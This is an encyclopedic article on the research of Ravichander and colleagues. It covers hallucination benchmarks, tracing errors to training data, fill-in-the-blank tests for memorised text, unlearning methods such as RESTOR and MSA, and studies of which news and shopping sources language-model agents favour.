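| Biographies | Describe the life of Iggy Azalea | A fact the reference source does not support | 13 |
| Yes-or-no questions | Say whether 7411 is a prime number | The wrong answer | 86 |
| Counting | Say how many planets begin with "m" and list them | A listed item that does not fit | 63 |

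In the other three domains, the model should decline requests for scientific references that support a false claim, for an account of a meeting between people who never lived at the same time, or for more items than exist, such as two continents containing the letter "v". GPT-4 answered 29% of these requests on average, the lowest rate of any model. It never described an impossible meeting, but it supplied references for 48% of the false claims.

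To score an answer, a program or another language model splits it into separate facts and checks each one. Suppose a model writes a Python program that imports *pandas*, *numpy* and *win32com*. The checker extracts the three names and looks them up in the package index. It finds the first two but not *win32com*, so one fact in three is a hallucination and the answer scores 33%. A model's score for the domain is the average over all the prompts it answered.

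GPT-4 produced *win32com*, a real module that people install under the name *pywin32*. Ravichander and colleagues list such naming differences among the sources of these errors, so some imports that the code score counts as errors would work.

They ran the benchmark on 14 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, several versions of Llama and Mistral, and OLMo, and collected about 150,000 responses. Larger models generally hallucinated less when they were supposed to answer, but size had no consistent effect on whether models declined when they should. A model's rank in one domain also did not reliably predict its rank in some others.

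Random guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions wrong, so GPT-4, with an error rate of 86%, leaned strongly towards the wrong answer. The right answer is always "yes" in the prime-number set, where every number is prime, and always "no" in the other two sets. RedPajama 3B, a much weaker model, had the lowest error rate, at 39%, but that probably reflects which word it tended to say rather than better reasoning.

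The low scores are also uncertain because the summaries were evaluated with GPT-3.5, whose labels matched a person's on 91 of 100 sampled facts. Since the better models had error rates of 2% to 4%, small differences between them could come from errors in its labels.

### Tracing hallucinations to training data

The researchers then used the tools from "What's In My Big Data?" to search training data for the facts that models had got wrong. They sorted the errors into three types.

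- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the training data, but the model still got it wrong.
- **Type B:** the training data contained the false statement, or a true one that the model took out of context.
- **Type C:** the training data contained neither the correct fact nor the false one.

An error can belong to both Type A and Type B. For example, a model might answer that Barack Obama was born in Kenya after training on both news reports that he was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that say Kenya.

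The pattern differed by domain. Depending on the model, 38% to 72% of the invented package names appeared in the training data (Type B). Some were names of private files that made sense only within one project. When models gave the wrong university for a US senator, the training data often contained the right one (Type A). For the impossible meetings, the two people's names rarely appeared in the same document, so the training data was unlikely to contain the story. For summaries, the facts were in the prompt. Of 100 hallucinations from the better models, 83 came from misreading the article and 17 from adding outside information.

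Ravichander and colleagues concluded that no single remedy would work. Letting a model look up documents could help with obscure facts, but only if a relevant document exists. If none does, the model needs to express uncertainty. Neither approach fixes errors the model makes in reading text it already has.

Of the models in this analysis, only OLMo had public training data. For the others, the researchers searched collections that the developers might have used, C4 for Llama and OpenWebText for GPT. Even for OLMo, finding a false statement in the data does not prove that it caused the error. To show that, researchers would have to change the data and see whether the model's answer changed. Ravichander's later work on unlearning deals with a similar question.

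All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores do not describe the assistants of 2026. Current models are far more capable, and many can search the web or run a program to test whether a number is prime. The benchmark is still useful as a source of errors to study. For *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), Yiyou Sun, Ravichander and others took prompts from its domains that a program can check, to trace hallucinations without relying on another model's judgement.

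### Detecting training data in closed models

Outsiders cannot search a model's training data when the company keeps it secret. In *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025), Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues asked whether someone who can only send prompts to a model can tell that it has memorised a text. Ravichander was the first of nine authors, and the paper was a candidate for an Outstanding Paper Award at the NAACL conference.

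They call their fill-in-the-blank tests "probes", but these are unrelated to probing classifiers. Each test hides a word that nobody could work out from the words around it. If the model restores the word, it has probably seen the text before. In one passage, a speaker tells someone that they are so far from her inner circle that they're "basically a hexagon", and a reader who did not know the book would be unlikely to guess "hexagon".

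To find such words, the researchers used surprisal, a measure from information theory. The surprisal of a word *w* is −log P(*w* | context), where P is the probability of the word given its context. With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. The researchers could not get these probabilities from closed models, so they estimated them with BERT, which is small enough to have memorised little. They hid the high-surprisal words one at a time and asked the target model to fill each gap. For fiction, they counted a passage as memorised if the model restored at least two words.

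They tested this on about 8,000 passages, some from popular books that the models had probably seen and others from books published in 2023, after the models' training data ended. The usual method was to give a model the start of a passage and compare its continuation with the original. The table shows precision (the share of flagged passages that came from the popular books), with recall in brackets, both as percentages. Random guessing would give a precision of about 50%.

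| Model | Continuing the passage | Restoring characters' names | Restoring words with high surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56.8 (63.6) | 82.2 (75.3) | 81.9 (61.8) |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.3 (69.7) | 83.1 (47.2) | 75.8 (11.7) |
| Llama-2-70B | 53.2 (34.7) | 75.8 (29.6) | 64.9 (8.5) |

Names worked best, but many texts have none, whereas surprisal can be applied to any kind of writing. The method was much more effective on GPT-4 than on the other two models. Existing methods that use Llama's own token probabilities reached a precision above 96% at a similar recall, so the researchers recommended them wherever a developer makes those probabilities available.

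News articles were harder to test. The researchers took 100 articles that *The New York Times* had listed as evidence in its lawsuit against OpenAI, and 100 CNN articles from 2023 that the models should not have seen. By May 2024 the models no longer reproduced the *Times* articles almost word for word, perhaps because OpenAI had added filters. On GPT-4, the best unfiltered version of the new test flagged 44 of the *Times* articles but also 24 of the CNN ones, for a precision of 64.7% and a recall of 44%. On GPT-3.5 it did little better than chance and worse than the older method.

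The test gave much clearer results when the researchers created the contamination themselves. After they trained GPT-3.5 on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, it restored 89.5% of the hidden words, up from 17.0%. They found almost no sign that the models had memorised CommonsenseQA, and slight evidence that GPT-4 had seen ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. One word GPT-4 restored there was "photosynthesis", in a question about what the process produces. This is weak evidence, because a model that knew some biology might have guessed the word.

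The method can only find text that a model has memorised, so a failure to restore the words does not show that the text was absent from training. The fiction test may also make the method look better than it is, because famous older books differ from new ones in other ways besides whether a model has seen them. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledged both limits and added that companies could train their models to defeat such tests.

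For a court, the rate of false identifications matters as much as the number of texts found. Even in the fiction test, nearly one in five passages flagged for GPT-4 was flagged wrongly. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*. Their method compares each suspect text with texts known to be absent from the training data, then selects a group of suspect texts while keeping the expected share of false identifications below a preset limit.

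## Faculty post at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, from 2025

Krishna Gummadi, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, hosted a talk by Ravichander in Saarbrücken on 4 March 2025, when she was a postdoctoral researcher in Seattle. In her abstract for *Illuminating Generative AI* (2025), Ravichander called the opacity of language models a primary obstacle to building reliable systems. The institute announced her appointment in its *News* (2025) on 19 September. She started in November, but her *Bio for Talks* still lists her as "incoming faculty".

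MPI-SWS appoints tenure-track faculty for six years and evaluates them in the sixth, after which it can offer a permanent contract. On those terms, Ravichander's evaluation would fall in 2030 or 2031. Faculty members choose their own research, lead a team and receive ongoing institute funding in addition to any grants they win. They may teach university courses.

### QUEST Lab

Ravichander's group is called QUEST Lab, short for "Quest for Understanding, Exploration, Synthesis, and Trust". In May 2026 it had four research interns: Sheikh Shafayat, Noam Dahan, Advaith Malladi and Abdullah Hashmat. It also listed 12 current and past student collaborators, nine of them from American universities.

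Ravichander lists three research areas on her homepage. The first is data-centric interpretability, which means explaining a model's behaviour through its training data, as she did when she traced hallucinations for HALoGEN. The second is creativity, where she wants models that go beyond the most typical patterns in their training data and help people find new ideas. The third is reliable information synthesis, which covers systems that find and combine accurate information, including agents (programs built on language models that search and act for a user).

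She also wants people who contribute data to have "meaningful agency" over their contributions. She does not define the phrase there, but her research addresses two practical parts of it. Contributors need to know whether a model has learned from their work, which her fill-in-the-blank tests in Seattle tried to detect. They also need a way to withdraw that work, which is difficult because a model does not store each document in one place for a developer to delete.

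### RESTOR

A developer could remove a document's influence by retraining the model without it, but this costs far too much for a large model. Unlearning methods instead try to change the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Researchers had usually tested these methods by checking whether the model no longer repeated the unwanted information and still did well on unrelated questions.

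*RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) added the harder requirement that successful unlearning should restore correct knowledge that false documents have overwritten in a model. Keivan Rezaei led the project as an intern at the Allen Institute for AI, and Ravichander was the last author.

The researchers collected 1,051 facts about 50 famous people. Llama-3 8B got 65.8% of them right. They then replaced facts with plausible false ones, such as a US birthplace for Nelson Mandela, and had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages containing the false facts. Training on passages with only false facts lowered the model's accuracy to 61.5%. When each passage also included five correct facts about unrelated subjects, accuracy fell to 44.5%, perhaps because the passages were longer and more varied.

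They tried three unlearning methods on the corrupted models, and none of the methods had access to the correct facts.

- **Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training by making the model worse at predicting the unwanted text.
- **KL divergence** pushes the model's predictions on that text away from those of the corrupted model.
- **Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** treats the text as a bad answer. For each token, it minimises (2/γ) log(1 + r^γ), where γ is a positive constant and r is the token's current probability divided by its probability in the corrupted model. As r approaches zero, so does this quantity, and the pressure on the model fades. Under gradient ascent it does not fade.

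On the most heavily corrupted model, NPO raised accuracy from 44.5% to 63.9%, almost the original level. KL divergence left it at 44.7%, and gradient ascent lowered it to 38.0%. The next table shows the percentage of questions with each outcome after unlearning on a slightly less corrupted model. It includes only questions that this model got wrong before unlearning and the original model got right.

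| Method | Correct answer returned | New wrong answer | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4 | 20.2 | 6.4 |
| KL divergence | 39.2 | 49.7 | 11.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 21.3 | 66.3 | 12.4 |

If the researchers had checked only whether the corrupted answer was gone, gradient ascent and NPO would have looked similar, scoring 88% and 94%. Gradient ascent also lost 32% of the answers that the corrupted model still had right, while NPO lost 4%.

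NPO's success means that the false passages had hidden much of the correct knowledge without erasing it. But recovery may have been easier in this experiment than it would be in practice, because the researchers used LoRA both to train the false facts into the model and to unlearn them. LoRA freezes the original weights (the adjustable numbers in the network) and trains a small set of added ones, while ordinary pretraining changes all the weights.

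Recovery also depended on how well the model had known a type of fact. The model usually recovered citizenship and spoken languages, but mostly did not recover causes of death and awards. In another test, the researchers replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with the names of five of the famous people, so that every "John" might become "Nelson Mandela". Accuracy on those five people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no method raised it above 32.4%.

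### Unlearning with earlier checkpoints

RESTOR's three methods start from the finished model, which has already absorbed the unwanted data. In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) proposed also using a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in training. Developers routinely save checkpoints so that they can resume training after a failure. Ravichander and Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland were joint last authors of the paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026.

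Their method, Model State Arithmetic (MSA), starts with a checkpoint from before the model met the unwanted data. Call its weights θ₀. The researchers train this checkpoint on the unwanted data, which gives new weights θ₁. The difference, θ₁ − θ₀, is an estimate of what the data does to a model, and they subtract it from the finished model. They can also train the checkpoint on a sample of data worth keeping, which gives θ₂, and add that difference back:

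θ(unlearned) = θ(finished) − α(θ₁ − θ₀) + β(θ₂ − θ₀)

The numbers α and β set the size of each correction. Going back to the checkpoint instead would discard everything the model learned afterwards.

The task vector, an older method, does the same subtraction but calculates the difference from the finished model. This starting point made a large difference on the RESTOR facts. Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.8% before corruption and 44.3% after it. The task vector left it at 44.5%, while MSA brought it to 64.0%. NPO reached only 48.5% in this experiment, although it had restored nearly everything in the earlier one. The two experiments used different versions of Llama, so NPO's success may depend heavily on the model and the training set-up.

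A second benchmark, TOFU, consists of questions about 200 invented authors. The researchers trained OLMo-2-7B on all of them and then tried to make it forget 20. For comparison, they trained an "ideal" model that never saw those 20. GPT-4o judged whether each answer about a forgotten author was closest to the true answer, the ideal model's answer or a wrong one. The table gives percentages of questions, and higher is better in every column.

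| Model | True answer forgotten | Answer matches the ideal model | Other authors remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 19 | 14 | 94 |
| MSA, checkpoint just before the authors | 84 | 42 | 82 |
| MSA, much earlier checkpoint | 78 | 31 | 64 |
| NPO | 71 | 30 | 76 |
| RMU | 92 | 8 | 94 |

RMU, another existing method, produced the most forgetting and did not reduce the model's knowledge of the other authors. But it often made the model refuse questions about the forgotten authors, and Rezaei and colleagues point out that a refusal can reveal which authors the model was meant to forget. MSA came closer to the ideal model's behaviour but lost some knowledge of the other authors. A model with no information about an author has to invent an answer, and two such models may invent different ones, so MSA's 42% is better than it looks.

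Unlearning for privacy should also stop outsiders from detecting that a text was in the training data. The researchers tested this by trying to remove the influence of four books from a model trained on 29. One standard attack scored 1.00 against the model before unlearning and 0.45 against a model trained without the four books. The attack still scored 1.00 after NPO, but scored 0.37 after MSA, a slight overcorrection.

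Rezaei and colleagues want developers to be able to honour the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law, which lets people ask for their data to be deleted. To use the method for this, a developer must have kept a suitable checkpoint and know when the model was first trained on the data. The checkpoint can be from some time before that point. On TOFU, one from more than 100 billion tokens earlier worked about as well as the last one before the data, but one from about 3.5 trillion tokens earlier did clearly worse, as the table shows. Outsiders can use the method only on models with public checkpoints, such as OLMo.

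In most of the tests, the unwanted data came at the very end of training. MSA also worked on a small model that then trained on about 20 million tokens of other text, but a full training run uses trillions. A real request might also concern text that appears in many places on the web, and someone would have to find all the copies first.

### Which sources models favour

Ravichander's first paper with colleagues at the institute is about agents that choose what people read and buy. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models favour information because of the source named beside it. Mohammad Aflah Khan was the first author, Gummadi a co-author and Ravichander the last author.

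They tested 12 models from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. In the direct version, they asked a model which of two sources was better. In the indirect version, they showed it two news stories with the same meaning but different wording, labelled them with different outlets, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. They varied the order and repeated this for every pair of outlets. A source's score is the share of comparisons it wins, so if only content mattered, every source would score about 50%. They ran similar tests with scientific journals and conferences, and with online shops.

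The larger models had strong preferences and mostly agreed with one another. Some preferences were sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers but 19% of the time for computer vision papers. Others were harder to justify. Models could judge an outlet differently depending on whether they read its age or its founding year. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its name but only 53% under its X handle, so it did not reliably connect the two, and an impostor with a plausible handle might exploit that weakness.

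Models' stated preferences often predicted their choices poorly. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend testing models under conditions close to their actual use.

They did this with news about 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that presents a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article on each event. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets when they could see the names. When the researchers swapped the labels, the models still tended to choose by outlet name, even picking right-leaning articles labelled as coming from left-leaning outlets. Earlier findings of political bias in the news that models recommend may therefore partly reflect a preference for particular outlets rather than for what the articles say.

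Telling the models not to favour any source barely helped and sometimes strengthened the preference. Telling them what to look for worked better. In a test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price.

Khan and colleagues looked for an explanation in training data, much as Ravichander had for hallucinations. They counted how often each outlet's name appeared near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large text collections, but the counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News had a high count and ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and ranked high. Two models built on the same Llama base had quite different preferences, which suggests that later training matters too, but the researchers did not establish a cause. They took no position on whether the preferences are undesirable,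 since a reader may well want an agent to favour reputable publishers.

Most of the 12 models were small even for 2025, and the main tests used content that differed only in wording. In October 2026, *Source Preference in the Wild*, by Song, Park and colleagues at Seoul National University, tested newer models such as GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash on real web searches for products, hotels and scientific papers. The study compared items that met the same requirements and rotated each list of results so that every item appeared in every position.

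All 12 models preferred some websites and avoided others in each type of search. For example, all favoured Walmart and ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. The researchers then looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model selected only one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the models typically chose the worse item 68% of the time, compared with 2% when the sites were reversed. Not every such choice is necessarily a mistake, because a site's reputation may reflect something the requirements leave out, such as how it handles returns. But when Song and colleagues swapped the site names on otherwise unchanged items, every model chose an item more often, on average, under the preferred name.

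They also showed one way such a preference can arise. They trained three models to choose the better of two products from invented shops, using data in which one shop had the better product 80% of the time. The models then chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when the two products were equally good. When each shop had the better product half the time, no preference developed. The same balanced training removed most of an existing preference for Amazon. This does not prove that commercial models acquired their preferences this way, but developers can check their training data for similar imbalances.

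Song and colleagues had similar trouble with instructions. Telling a model that a shop's web address had nothing to do with its prices changed its choices by about one percentage point. Telling it that the avoided shop was usually cheap reduced its preference for the other shop by 7 to 23 points, but this works by introducing an opposite assumption that may be false. When the listings omitted prices, adding the same price to both products reduced the preference by 3 to 28 points without telling the model anything about either shop.
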